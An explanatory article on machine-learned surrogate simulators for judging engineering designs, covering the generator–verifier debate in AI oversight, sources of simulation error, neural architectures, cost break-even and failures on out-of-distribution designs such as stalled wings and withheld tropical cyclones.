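# Machine-learned surrogate simulators as judges of new engineering designs

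## What it takes to judge a new design without building it

A surrogate simulator is a statistical model that quickly approximates a slow physics simulation. Engineers run the simulation on many example designs, train a model (now usually a neural network) on the results, and use it to predict how other designs will behave. A prediction takes seconds or less, while the simulation may take hours. Designers have long used surrogates to screen candidates before spending money on the promising ones. AI systems now propose large numbers of designs too, and surrogates might help people tell which ones will work before anyone builds them.

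Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) set up a small version of this problem in *WingBench*. They asked AI agents, all running on the same language model, to design a wing for flight a little below the speed of sound. Thirty-eight numbers describe each wing, and the score is its lift-to-drag ratio, roughly how much weight it carries for each unit of drag. An agent could evaluate up to 4,096 wings with a surrogate, at about a second each, and up to 32 with computational fluid dynamics (CFD), which numerically simulates the air flowing around the wing. One CFD evaluation took 30.4 processor-core-hours on average, or nearly two hours on the 16-core machine that the benchmark specifies. At that rate, evaluating all 4,096 candidates with CFD would occupy the machine for more than ten months, compared with a little over an hour for the surrogate.

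In one run, an agent chose a sharply swept wing with a predicted score of 20.64, but the CFD software could not process the shape. The agent then reduced the sweep. The surrogate predicted 18.30 for the new wing, and CFD gave 16.04. The next candidate had a better prediction, 19.08, but a worse CFD score, 15.74. The surrogate overestimated the scores of both these wings and ranked them in the wrong order.

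### Whether judging is easier than designing

In discussions of AI oversight, the agent that proposes the wings is the generator, and the person or system that decides whether a wing is good enough is the verifier. A bad wing that the verifier passes is a false accept. The distinction between generator and verifier matters because people may have to supervise systems that design better than they do. A supervisor is of little use against a better designer unless judging a wing takes less skill than designing one. If it does, the supervisor can set a test, let the system work by any method, and examine only the result. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike relies on the premise that judging takes less skill. A person will miss many of the bugs in code written by a language model, but confirming a suspected bug that a second model points out is much easier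 than finding it.

The AI researcher Jason Wei argues in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) that some tasks, such as a Sudoku, are much easier to check than to solve. He also gives exceptions. Adding two 900-digit numbers is about as much work to check as to do, and a novel diet takes a sentence to propose but years to test. His most useful observation for engineering is that preparation can make checking easier, as an answer key does for a maths competition and a good set of test cases does for code. A surrogate is preparation of the same kind, since it requires thousands of simulations up front, after which each check takes about a second.

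Wei's "verifier's law" is that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He lists five properties that make a task verifiable: people agree on what a good solution is, a check is fast, many checks can run at once, the check tracks real quality closely, and solutions fall on a continuous scale. A wing surrogate does well on four of these, but it may not track real quality closely, since a score of 19.08 alone gives no sign that it will fall to 15.74.

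John Wentworth, in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), denies that verification is easy in general. He attributes the opposite view to Paul Christiano, a fellow alignment researcher, and traces much of their disagreement about delegating work to AI to this difference. Wentworth argues that anyone who deeply researches any object in their house will usually find a flaw that the buyer never noticed and would have paid to fix. Because buyers don't notice these flaws, manufacturers have no reason to fix them. He also imagines an expensive one-off project in which a hundred workers each make a part and the product fails. Even afterwards, a worker can't tell whether his own part was at fault. The difficulty is starker in computer science, where anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it stops.

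Much of this dispute depends on which tasks one compares. A commenter on Wentworth's post notes that making something simple may well be easier than checking every possible thing, even if checking a thing of a given complexity may also be easier than making it. Another commenter explains that the first comparison matters in practice because people who make things can stay within the part of a subject they understand, while people who check them must deal with whatever arrives.

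Both points apply to wings, though not in quite the same way as to refrigerators. Producing a wing design takes no effort, since almost any 38 numbers will define one. Finding a good one takes a search that consists largely of judging candidates, so judging one design nearly always takes less work than the search that led to it. In this narrow sense, the premise of easy verification holds. But an overseer who repeats the agent's own surrogate prediction gets the same number and learns nothing. An independent judgement has to come from a source other than that prediction, and the relevant question is how much work it takes to get one.

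An overseer could also refuse any design too strange to judge. This gives some protection against flaws that leave the overseer unsure, but none where the overseer is confident and wrong. A surrogate that returns only a score, with no estimate of its uncertainty, makes that mistake more likely. Refusal has another drawback in engineering, because the strange designs are often the ones people wanted an AI designer for. Lift-to-drag ratio is also only one property of a wing. A wing with an excellent score may still flutter, crack or cost too much to make. Wentworth makes the same complaint about household goods.

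### The chain of substitutes

Nobody can measure a wing that doesn't exist, so anyone judging it has to judge a substitute. The judgment is ultimately about how a particular wing will perform on a particular aircraft through years of gusts, ice and repairs. A physical test, such as a scale model in a wind tunnel, is cheaper than finding out in service, but it covers only some of the conditions the wing will meet, and its instruments have errors.

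A solver, a conventional program that computes a design's behaviour from the equations of physics, is cheaper still. To compute airflow, a CFD solver divides the space around the wing into a mesh of small cells, applies an approximate form of the equations to each cell, and adjusts the pressures and velocities until they settle. Sometimes they don't settle, or the software can't fit a mesh around the shape. In WingBench, 4,009 of 6,629 requests for a CFD evaluation from agents and conventional optimizers returned no score, and about two thirds of those failures came from meshing. When Yang and colleagues ran 1,913 of the failed shapes through the original meshing script, one succeeded with the default 81 layers of cells and 605 succeeded with 129. A missing score is thus weak evidence that a wing would perform badly, because it shows only that the solver, as configured, produced no result.

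Running the surrogate takes the least computing time of any step in judging a new design. *ShapeBench* (Fazliani, Chawla and colleagues, 2026) lists computing times for eight kinds of aircraft and car design. For a passenger car, CFD takes about 90 processor-hours and the surrogate takes 0.02, or a little over a minute. For a delta wing, CFD takes 450 processor-hours and the surrogate takes a tenth of a second on a graphics processor. The surrogate saves far less time on a two-dimensional wing section, because the conventional solver finishes in about half a second.

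A surrogate's accuracy depends on its training distribution, the range and mix of designs and conditions in its training examples. *SuperWing* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) contains 4,239 wings and 28,856 flow solutions at various speeds and angles to the air. Networks trained on it reach an error of 2.5 drag counts on examples held back from training (one count is a drag coefficient of 0.0001), a good result for wings from the same mix. WingBench describes its wings in the same 38 numbers and lets an agent search a region that contains 93 per cent of the dataset's designs but also allows substantial extrapolation beyond them. Its surrogate was trained only on simulations that had converged, and Yang, Xia and colleagues found that it frequently predicts strong scores in regions where the CFD software is unreliable.

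A digital twin is a computer model of one particular physical object, updated with measurements from that object, so an unbuilt design can't have one yet. Twins of existing machines can still give evidence of how much a solver's results differ from reality on similar designs.

Surrogates are much older than deep learning. In the 1950s statisticians fitted simple polynomials, called response surfaces, to the results of physical experiments, and engineers later did the same with simulations. From the 1980s statisticians modelled the simulation as an unknown function, using a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar inputs give similar outputs and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. Gaussian processes suit problems with few inputs and little data but become intractable on large datasets, as Jakeman, Barba and colleagues (2025) note in *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy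 Scientific Machine Learning*. Deep neural networks need much more data but can handle far larger inputs. By November 2026, Cenzato, Karch and Luckow had compared six neural architectures in *Ground-Wing*, including convolutional, graph-based and transformer networks, at predicting the pressure and friction over the whole surface of a wing. Methods for building surrogates have perhaps received more attention than methods for judging whether to trust them. *Surrogates for Physics-based and Data-driven Modelling of Parametric Systems* (2026), a review of methods for building surrogates, calls extrapolation and error estimation extremely relevant but refers the reader elsewhere for a full treatment.

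### Four sources of error

Each substitute adds an error of its own. Write *y* for what the finished wing would do, *g* for the exact solution of the solver's equations with the correct inputs, *f* for the exact solution with the inputs the engineer actually used, *h* for the number the solver computes and *s* for the surrogate's prediction. Then

y − s = (y − g) + (g − f) + (f − h) + (h − s)

This is true trivially, because the intermediate terms cancel. It is useful because the four brackets have different causes and different remedies.

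| Term | Name | Typical cause | How to estimate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| y − g | Model discrepancy | The equations omit or simplify some physics, such as turbulence | Measure a physical object |
| g − f | Input error | Wrong or uncertain speeds, dimensions or material properties | Rerun the solver over the plausible range |
| f − h | Numerical error | Cells too coarse, or a calculation that stopped too early | Refine the mesh and compare |
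| h − s | Surrogate error | Too few training examples like this design | Run the solver on the same design |

The first three rows follow a standard division. Roy and Oberkampf (2011), in *A comprehensive framework for verification, validation, and uncertainty quantification in scientific computing*, divide the sources of uncertainty in a simulation into model inputs, numerical approximation and model form. Smyl (2025), in *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation*, writes the total error as a sum of the same three parts. Replacing the solver with a surrogate adds the last row. *A Surrogate-Assisted Uncertainty-Aware Bayesian Validation Framework* (2021) points out that ignoring this added source of error can bias an engineer's later inferences.

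For the wing with a predicted score of 18.30 and a CFD score of 16.04, the surrogate error is 2.26, or 14 per cent of the CFD score. The other three errors are unknown. WingBench treats the CFD score as the truth, which is reasonable for comparing search methods, but nobody has tested that wing in a wind tunnel.

Structural, input and numerical effects are hard to separate in practice. Smyl stresses that they can resemble one another, so data may determine only certain combinations of them. They can also cancel, so a solver with a coarse mesh and a poor turbulence model may predict the right drag by luck. Experiments don't fully separate these effects either, because the difference between a simulation and a measurement includes the measurement's own error. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers' standard, as *Verification and Validation* (2021) presents it, accounts for that error.

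Specialists also disagree about how to combine the separate errors into a total. The simplest way is to treat each error as random noise and sum the variances. Roy and Oberkampf call this unfounded for numerical errors, which behave like a systematic bias because running the same solver on the same mesh again produces the same error. The objection seems to apply to surrogates too, since a trained network normally makes exactly the same error each time it evaluates the same wing.

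### Two meanings of "verification"

Engineers use the word "verification" more narrowly than people who write about AI oversight. As Jakeman and colleagues summarize it, verification means checking whether a program solves its equations correctly, and validation means checking whether those equations are the right ones for the purpose. *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (US National Academies, 2012) divides verification into checking that the code carries out the intended algorithm and checking how accurately the algorithm solves the equations. In the notation above, verification concerns *f* − *h*, while validation concerns mainly *y* − *g* and requires physical observations. Verifying a *design*, in the wider sense that applies to generators and verifiers, means deciding from *h* or *s* alone whether *y* will meet the requirement.

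Verification and validation, in their narrow senses, don't fit surrogates well. A solver's developers derive a method for solving conservation laws, while a surrogate's developers train a network on pairs of inputs and outputs, from which it may learn relationships that are not causal. Many surrogates solve no equations, so there is nothing to verify in the engineer's sense, and the nearest equivalent is checking that the surrogate agrees with the solver. That agreement doesn't validate the surrogate, because a network that reproduced its solver perfectly would also reproduce the solver's mistakes about turbulence.

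The National Academies committee treats both checks as measurements of a difference, made separately for each quantity of interest, so neither check shows that a simulation is accurate in general. A simulation may accurately predict the average stress in a part but not the maximum stress, which is often what breaks the part.

### Three kinds of novelty

How much these errors matter depends on what is new about the design. The mildest case is a new combination of values for familiar parameters, such as a little more sweep and a thinner root. With two or three parameters, such a design often lies between known examples, but with 38 it rarely does. A 38-dimensional box has about 275 billion corners, while SuperWing has only 4,239 wings. The National Academies committee remarks that in such spaces virtually any new problem lies outside the region enclosed by existing observations. Jakeman and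 colleagues point out that a model used for design needs to be accurate only along the optimizer's path, but nobody knows that path when choosing the training examples. The errors that matter in this case are mostly the surrogate's, and a solver run can expose them.

A new shape or layout is harder to judge. No setting of the 38 numbers describes a wing that splits in two halfway along, so a surrogate that takes those numbers as input can't represent it. Networks that take the surface itself as input can represent more shapes. Yang, Tang and colleagues report strong predictions, without further training, for two standard research wings from outside their dataset, the DLR-F6 and NASA's Common Research Model. That is encouraging, although both are still swept wings for flight near the speed of sound. The meshing software can also fail on an unfamiliar layout, and then the solver can't evaluate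 the design either.

New physics is the worst case. Sometimes the solver's equations cover a phenomenon that is missing from the training data. A racing car's wing runs close to the road, which changes the flow beneath it, and Cenzato and colleagues built their dataset because other wing datasets leave out this ground effect. More solver runs can fill such a gap. In other cases the equations themselves are inadequate. Roy and Oberkampf mention damage, misuse, hostile environments, and complete systems for which engineers have test data only on the components. A solver run can't expose this kind of error, because the solver has the same error as the surrogate, so the overseer has to run a physical test.

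## How a neural surrogate is built and what it costs

Most of a surrogate's cost usually comes before its first prediction, from running the solver on the training designs and then training the network.

### From solver runs to a drag figure

The first step is to choose the training designs. In *AB-UPT for Automotive and Aerospace Applications*, Alkin, Kurle and colleagues (2025) trained a surrogate on SHIFT-Wing, a public dataset of variations on NASA's Common Research Model. Seven parameters, including sweep and twist, set the shape of each wing and fuselage. The dataset's creators chose the combinations by Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each parameter's range into as many slices as there are designs and uses every slice once. A modest number of designs then covers the full range of each parameter, though not every combination of values.

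A CFD solver then computed the flow for 1,698 combinations of shape, speed and angle to the air. This step can take an enormous amount of computation. One simulation in DrivAerML, a dataset of car aerodynamics, took 61,000 processor-hours, according to *GeoPT* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026). The DrivAerML solver follows the larger eddies of turbulent air through time, whereas solvers that need less computation average over them. The dataset has 500 car shapes, which differ in 16 parameters, according to *A Benchmarking Framework for AI models in Automotive Aerodynamics* (2025).

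For each wing, the solver produces fields: the pressure and friction at about 3 million points on the surface, and the pressure and velocity at 6 million points in the surrounding air. A network learns to predict these fields from the shape and the flight conditions. Training adjusts the network's internal weights to reduce a loss, a single number for how far its predictions are from the solver's results. A common choice is

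loss = average of |F(x; G, S) − u(x)|²

where G is the shape, S the conditions, x a point, F the network's prediction at that point and u the solver's value. Alkin and colleagues used the absolute difference instead of its square, which makes training less sensitive to a few large errors. They trained on 80 per cent of the simulations and held back the rest for validation and testing.

The last step turns the fields into numbers that an engineer can compare with a requirement. The force on a wing is a sum over its whole surface:

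force = ∮ [ −(p − p∞) n + τ ] dA

Here p is the predicted pressure, p∞ the pressure far from the wing, n the direction pointing out of the surface and τ the friction per unit area. The part of this force along the oncoming air is the drag, and the part perpendicular to it is the lift. Overestimates at some points and underestimates at others partly cancel in the sum. Errors don't cancel this way in peak stress, because it is the largest single value in a field and an error at one point can make it wrong.

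A network becomes accurate mainly at predicting what its loss measures. In *Automotive Crash Dynamics Modeling Accelerated with Machine Learning*, Nabian, Chavare and colleagues (2025) trained crash surrogates at NVIDIA and General Motors with a loss that covered only the positions of points in the car body. The predicted displacements closely matched the solver's, but the predicted accelerations, which are an important sign of how badly a crash would hurt the occupants, did not. The researchers suspect that the loss caused this.

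A physics-informed loss adds a second term:

loss = error against solver data + λ × size of the residual

The residual is the amount by which a prediction fails to satisfy the governing equations, and λ sets its weight. In the extreme case, the network trains on the equations alone and needs no solver runs, but such networks have a poor record as replacements for solvers. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, describe them as orders of magnitude slower than standard methods at solving equations, and often unable to reach a reasonable answer even on toy problems. The aircraft and crash surrogates above use no residual term.

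### Neural operators, graph networks and transformers

A neural operator learns a map from one function to another, for example from the permeability of the ground at every point to the water pressure at every point. In principle, it can work on a coarse grid or a fine one. The best-known example is the Fourier neural operator. *Cost-Accuracy Trade-offs* (Huang and Stuart, 2026) uses a modified form of it. Each layer of a Fourier neural operator breaks a field into waves, keeps the long ones, multiplies them by learned weights, adds them up again and combines the result with a local correction. Each wave spans the whole region, so distant parts can affect each other within one layer. The fast version of this calculation needs a regular grid, so it suits a box of fluid better than the surface of a car.

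Graph networks work directly on the solver's mesh. In MeshGraphNet, one of the two architectures that Nabian and colleagues tested, every mesh point has a list of numbers. Each layer computes a message from each of a point's neighbours, adds up the messages and uses the sum to update the point's list. This suits a crash, in which neighbouring pieces of metal push on each other, but information moves only one step along the mesh per layer. With 15 layers and about 85,000 points, a dent in the front bumper can't influence the back of the car within a single pass.

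Transformers, the networks behind language models, compute interactions between every pair of points. The computation grows with the square of the number of points, which makes it impractical for a mesh of millions. Transolver instead assigns the points, in learned proportions, to a small number of groups (128 in the crash study), computes interactions among the groups, and passes the results back to the points. AB-UPT, the model that Alkin and colleagues used, picks several thousand anchor points, computes interactions among those, and derives the values at all other points from the anchors. *Transolver-3* (2026) uses reductions of this kind to extend the approach to meshes of 160 million cells.

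Transformers are currently the most accurate surrogates for car aerodynamics. *CarBench* (Elrefaie, Shu and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven models at predicting surface pressure on 1,154 unseen cars. The error ranged from 38 per cent for a simple point-based network to 14 per cent for AB-UPT, and transformers took the top four places. AB-UPT came first using weights that its developers supplied. When Elrefaie and colleagues trained it themselves on the benchmark's data, its error rose to 15 per cent, slightly higher than that of two versions of Transolver.

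### Accuracy on familiar designs

Alkin and colleagues' network predicted lift and drag to within 2 per cent of the solver's values on wings held back from training. Its friction predictions were off by about 13 per cent on average, so much of that error must either cancel out or matter little in the total force. Training took about 25 hours on one graphics processor. At the higher of the two flight speeds, the network's lift predictions remained accurate when it was trained on 56 simulations instead of 448.

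The 2 per cent figure depends on using the solver's mesh, though. The solver adds cells wherever it finds a shock wave, so the positions of the mesh points reflect part of the solution. A new wing has no such mesh until a solver has analysed it. When Alkin and colleagues gave the trained network an ordinary, evenly spaced mesh, its accuracy fell sharply. They restored the accuracy by training with even meshes from the start, and this version computes the forces on a new wing in 0.6 seconds.

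Error percentages from different studies can be misleading to compare. For sport utility vehicles, Alkin and colleagues report an average surface-pressure error of 0.0064 per cent, while the same type of network has an error of 14 per cent in CarBench. Much of the gap comes from the denominator. The 0.0064 per cent is relative to atmospheric pressure, roughly 101,000 pascals, so the error is about 6.5 pascals. But atmospheric pressure pushes on all sides of the car and has no effect on drag. Air that hits a car at 30 metres per second exerts an extra pressure of only about 550 pascals, and 6.5 pascals is more than 1 per cent of that. CarBench also uses different cars and a measure that gives large errors more weight. It doesn't evaluate drag, so its 14 per cent doesn't directly show how well a model would rank two cars.

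Crashes are harder to predict because parts fold and collide. In *Crash Assessment via Mesh-Based Graph Neural Networks and Physics-Aware Attention*, Curtosi, Ruiz Ruiz and colleagues (2026) simulated 200 variants of a car sliding sideways into a pole and trained neural networks on 150 of them. The networks predict each point's acceleration, compute its new position and repeat from there, so early errors carry forward. The best network combined a graph network with a transformer and had an average position error of 3.2 millimetres on 25 test cars.

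Curtosi and colleagues also measured the space left for the occupant, which the loss did not include. The best network predicted 4.2 millimetres too little space on average, with a standard deviation of 10.1 millimetres. A network that could not represent new contact between parts predicted 46 millimetres too much, and overestimating the space can cause a false accept.

All these test designs came from the same families as the training designs, and errors on unfamiliar designs are usually larger.

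### Pre-training on shapes and other physics

Because solver runs take so much computation, researchers have looked for training data that takes less to produce. In *NeuralCFD*, Bleeker, Dorfer and colleagues (2025) trained a network first on fast, less accurate simulations of cars and then on slower, more accurate ones. It matched a network trained only on the slower simulations while using less than half as many of them.

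A more ambitious approach pre-trains one model on a wide range of data and adapts it to each new problem with a few solver runs. Earlier models of this kind, such as Poseidon and DPOT, were trained on large amounts of solver data on regular grids. GeoPT, which Wu and colleagues developed at MIT and Tsinghua University, uses no solver data in pre-training.

Wu and colleagues took more than 10,000 shapes of cars, aircraft and boats from a public library. They placed points in and around each shape, gave each point a random velocity, and moved it in a straight line until it hit the surface and stuck. A network learned to predict the distance and direction from each point to the surface as the point moved. Generating 1.3 million samples took about three days on 80 processor cores. To adapt the network to a real problem, engineers replace the random velocities with meaningful ones, such as wind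 speed and direction, and continue training on solver results. The motion seems essential, because pre-training on static shapes alone made a car surrogate worse than no pre-training.

Across five benchmarks of cars, aircraft, ships and crashes, GeoPT matched a network trained from scratch on the full data with 20 to 60 per cent fewer solver runs. The largest saving was on ship hulls, whose shapes vary widely. Each full training set contained only about 100 designs, so GeoPT saved about 20 to 60 runs per benchmark. Even 20 runs can be expensive, since 20 simulations like those in DrivAerML take 1.2 million processor-hours.

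*With a feel for physics, AI models simulate a wider range* (Shipps, 2026) reports that GeoPT's developers see it as a step towards a foundation model for physics. The evidence that it works across many kinds of physics is weaker than the evidence that it needs less training data. On simulated lighting, which is very different from the other benchmarks, GeoPT reduced the error only from 0.097 to 0.090. Points that move in straight lines also contain no information about turbulence or buckling steel, so that information still has to come from solver runs. *Fluid Intelligence* (Ashton, Brandstetter and Mishra, 2025) points out that industrial CFD has no universal set of equations, because the equations change with the choice of turbulence model. A general surrogate would have to take that choice into account.

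### When a surrogate pays for itself

Suppose that a solver run costs C, that a surrogate needs N such runs and a further T for training, and that each prediction costs c. After Q predictions the surrogate has cost NC + T + Qc, while the solver would have cost QC. The two are equal when

Q = (NC + T) / (C − c)

If a surrogate needs 1,000 training simulations at 1,000 core-hours each, plus 50,000 core-hours for training, building it takes 1,050,000 core-hours. If its predictions take almost no compute and each replaces one simulation, it saves that much compute after 1,050,000 / 1,000 = 1,050 predictions.

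Building a surrogate for a one-off design is very wasteful, since it takes 1,050,000 core-hours to replace a simulation that takes 1,000. It is still wasteful for comparing 50 variants, which the solver can do in 50,000 core-hours. But an automated search through 10,000 candidates would take the solver 10 million core-hours, and a surrogate would save nearly 90% of that. Surrogates are therefore well suited to AI designers. Someone with a single design can also benefit if another organization has already trained a suitable surrogate, but the design must closely resemble those in the training data, and unusual designs are the least likely to do so.

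Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations*, derive a rule from this calculation. If each training run takes at least as much computation as the solver run that a prediction replaces, the break-even number always exceeds the number of training runs. SuperWing contains 28,856 flow solutions, so by this rule a surrogate trained on that many would have to replace more than 28,856 solver runs before it saved any computation. WingBench allows an agent 4,096 surrogate evaluations, so one search would fall far short of that number.

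Prediction speed, which developers advertise most, barely affects the break-even number. In the example above, cutting c from one core-hour to one core-second lowers it by about one. Training can affect it far more. Nabian and colleagues' 150 crash simulations took about 10 minutes each, or 25 hours if run one after another. Training for 8,000 passes through the data at 110 seconds each takes about ten days on eight graphics processors. Measured in elapsed time, that surrogate would break even after roughly 1,600 predictions.

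The next table varies the original example, with T still at 50,000 core-hours and c near zero.

| Assumption | Predictions needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 1,000 training runs | 1,050 |
| 400 training runs, with GeoPT's largest saving of 60 per cent | 450 |
| 56 training runs, as in Alkin and colleagues' small wing test | 106 |
| 1,000 training runs, but a cheaper solver setting at 100 core-hours is as accurate as the surrogate | 10,500 |

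### Whether surrogates will replace most simulation

Optimists expect the fixed costs to become unimportant. A carmaker evaluates similar car bodies for decades, and a software company can sell one surrogate to many carmakers, so the costs could be spread over a very large number of predictions. Pre-training may reduce the number of solver runs, and fast predictions would let engineers examine designs they would never have paid to simulate. Ashton and colleagues, who include researchers at NVIDIA and the surrogate developer Emmi AI, say that the best models are approaching the accuracy of conventional solvers for specific uses, but they also call generalization a key question.

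PhysicsX, a London company that builds surrogates for industry, raised $300 million in June 2026 at a valuation of $2.4 billion from investors including Nvidia and Siemens (Deutscher, 2026, *PhysicsX reels in $300M to speed up hardware design with AI*). To train its car models, the company automatically generates variations on 260 baseline designs.

In an interview for *AI scale-up PhysicsX comes to Singapore with ambition to accelerate industrial innovation* (Subhani, 2026), the chief executive of PhysicsX, Jacomo Corbo, said he expects a future in which "simulation is done by AI inference across the full engineering life cycle". The article describes AI predictions as more accurate because companies can fine-tune the models on operational data. That is possible in principle, since measurements reflect physical effects that a solver's equations leave out, but the article gives no figures.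 Corbo also tells customers that they can keep their existing tools, including numerical solvers, so for now PhysicsX is selling its surrogates as an addition to those tools.

McGreivy and Hakim's review is the best-known challenge to claims about surrogates' speed. They searched for every paper that both used machine learning to solve fluid-related equations and compared its speed with a standard solver's. They left out networks trained on the equations alone, which they considered already known to be slower. Of the 82 papers they found, 76 claimed that machine learning was faster.

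McGreivy and Hakim then checked whether each comparison was fair. The network and the solver had to be compared at equal accuracy or equal running time, and the solver had to be efficient for the problem at hand. Without the first requirement, a researcher could make a solver look much faster than itself by running it on a coarser mesh and comparing the rough answer with a precise one. Sixty of the 76 papers (79 per cent) failed at least one requirement. When McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger solvers, the solver beat the network in seven. They also found evidence that negative results often go unreported, which would make the networks look even better in the literature.

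Most of the repeated comparisons involved one- or two-dimensional problems on simple regions, where good solvers are extremely fast, so they don't show that CFD is faster than a surrogate for a whole car. But comparisons for cars also need to be made at equal accuracy, and the last row of the table shows how much this can matter. Industrial papers often still omit this. For example, Curtosi and colleagues report that their crash surrogate takes 2.6 seconds, about 350 times faster than the 15-minute simulation of their reduced car model, but they did not time a coarser simulation that was only as accurate as the surrogate.

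Other researchers have since made fairer comparisons. *When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver* (2026), a direct response to the review, tests a surrogate on a simulation of neutrinos interacting with matter. It compares the running time of the whole program with that of the production solver at the same fidelity and finds no speedup.

Huang, Wang and colleagues included the computation for generating data and training when they tested a Fourier neural operator on water seeping through porous ground. With 1,000 training runs, the operator had to make about 30,000 predictions on a coarse grid, or 900,000 on a fine one, before it saved computation overall compared with the solver. This is a hard case for a surrogate because the solver needs so little computation. They also re-examined an application in the original paper on Fourier neural operators, where a 440-fold speedup per prediction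 shrinks to about 1.5-fold once data generation and training are included.

Huang and Stuart's comparison favoured surrogates more, because it left out the work of producing data and training the networks. They compared networks with well-matched solvers on underground flow, a swirling two-dimensional flow and the air pressure on vehicles. In all three, the networks were much faster at low to moderate accuracy, and the solvers were faster when the required accuracy was high. More training data brought diminishing improvements. On vehicles, the network had a structural advantage because it predicted the surface pressure directly, while the solver first had to compute all the air around the vehicle. For judging designs, the way the speed advantage depends on accuracy is more informative than any single speed-up. A moderately accurate surrogate can reject a wing that misses its drag target by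 20 per cent, but it isn't accurate enough to pass one that meets the target by only half a per cent.

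## Accuracy on designs unlike the training data

Developers usually report a surrogate's error as an average over test designs from the same distribution as the training designs. A design outside that distribution affects neither this average nor the training loss, so the surrogate can be wrong about it by any amount without changing the reported error.

### A wing beyond the stall

Suppose engineers train a surrogate on wings tilted by up to 12 degrees to the oncoming air. Over this range the lift coefficient, which is lift adjusted for speed, air density and wing area, rises by 0.1 per degree, from 0 to 1.2. The surrogate learns this straight line and predicts 1.8 at 18 degrees. But at that angle the wing has stalled, meaning the air no longer follows its upper surface, and the lift coefficient is only about 1.1.

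The prediction is 64 per cent too high. Lift grows with the square of speed, so an aircraft that needed the predicted lift to stay up would have to fly 28 per cent faster than planned. Yet the surrogate could be perfect on every test wing at up to 12 degrees. Even if the test set included a few stalled wings, the average error might not reveal the problem. If 1 per cent of the wings have an error of 0.7 and the rest have an error of 0.01, the average is only 0.017.

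Engineers have to assume something about the physics to bound the error at 18 degrees. They might assume that neither the true lift nor the predicted lift changes by more than 0.1 per degree. Both are 1.2 at 12 degrees, so at 18 degrees they can differ by at most 2 × 0.1 × 6 = 1.2. That bound holds here, but it is as large as the highest lift in the training data, so it is useless for accepting a wing. The assumption is also doubtful, because the figure of 0.1 comes from wings that hadn't stalled, and lift can fall more steeply in a stall.

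A solver has an advantage because it applies the same conservation laws at 18 degrees as at 12. But the standard industrial method averages over turbulence, and Ashton and colleagues note that this limits its accuracy when the flow separates on a large scale, as in a deep stall. A solver run at 18 degrees would probably show that the surrogate is badly wrong without giving the exact lift.

### Which designs count as unfamiliar

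If tilt is the only parameter, anything above 12 degrees is out of distribution. With SuperWing's 38 parameters, a typical wing is unusual in at least one. If each parameter independently has a 90 per cent chance of falling in its usual range, only about 2 per cent (0.9³⁸) of the wings in the training mix fall in the usual range for all 38.

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) discuss two definitions of "outside the training data" in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. Under the first, an example is outside if it lies beyond the convex hull of the training data, the smallest region without dents that contains every training example. In many dimensions the hull is too hard to compute and, as the National Academies committee remarked, virtually every new case lies outside it. They therefore used a simpler rule, which counts an example as outside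 if at least one variable exceeds its range in the training data.

Checking whether each design variable falls within its range in the training data misses new combinations. A wing with both the most sweep and the thinnest root in the dataset would pass this check, even if no training wing came close to having both. The result also depends on which variables engineers use to describe the design. Accuracy probably depends most on whether the training data included similar flow, such as air separating or a shock wave forming, and engineers may not know what flow a new design will produce until they have run the solver.

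### Tests on engineering designs

The direct way to measure how unfamiliar designs affect a surrogate's accuracy is to train it on some design families, test it on another, and report the errors for both. But Ashton and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that most industrially relevant studies had used small datasets, each made for a single use, such as road-car aerodynamics, with one solver set-up. Testing on designs held back from such a dataset doesn't measure how a surrogate performs on a different family.

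The SuperWing networks performed well on two research wings from outside their dataset. The wings' shapes were new, but the flow around them probably resembled the flow in the training data. But Alkin and colleagues' network lost much of its accuracy on an evenly spaced mesh. A change of mesh that looks trivial to an engineer can therefore reduce accuracy more than a change of wing.

### Cyclones withheld from training

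Weather forecasting provides much more evidence. AI weather models are surrogates for the physics-based programs that forecasting centres run. Most learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics model. The models predict the state of the atmosphere some hours ahead and repeat the step to forecast several days. They are very accurate on average. GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model, beat the high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) on 90 per cent of 1,380 measures (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026, *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, a review of 73 studies).

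Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, trained the AI weather model FourCastNet on data from 1979 to 2015, with and without strong tropical cyclones. Stronger storms have lower air pressure at their centre, so the researchers deleted every sample in which sea-level pressure fell below 988 hectopascals anywhere in the tropics. This removed nearly all cyclones of Category 3 and above. As a control, they deleted the same number of samples at random but kept the strong storms. They tested the networks on 20 cyclones of Category 5, the highest category, from 2018 to 2023.

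The networks trained on the full data or the control data forecast these storms fairly well, but somewhat underestimated their strength. The networks trained without strong cyclones predicted pressures only slightly below 980 hectopascals, while the Category 5 storms in this dataset fall below 970. When a forecast began with a storm stronger than any in training, these networks predicted that it would weaken.

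All three sets of networks scored similarly on global weather and on weaker cyclones, so the standard tests did not reveal the error. Nor was it apparent from the forecasts, which showed an unremarkable Category 3 storm. If a surrogate made this kind of mistake about the load on a structure, it could cause a false accept.

Sun and colleagues also removed strong cyclones in either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific from the training data. The networks could still forecast pressures well below 970 hectopascals for many of that ocean's Category 5 storms. For 3 of 13 western Pacific storms, they did about as well as networks trained on all the data.

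Training on strong storms from outside the tropics did not help the networks in the same way. The training data still contained many of these storms with pressures below 988 hectopascals, but they get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones get theirs from condensing water vapour. A check on the global range of pressure would therefore have classed the Category 5 cyclones as similar to the training data, even though the networks failed on them.

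### Patterns learned in other places

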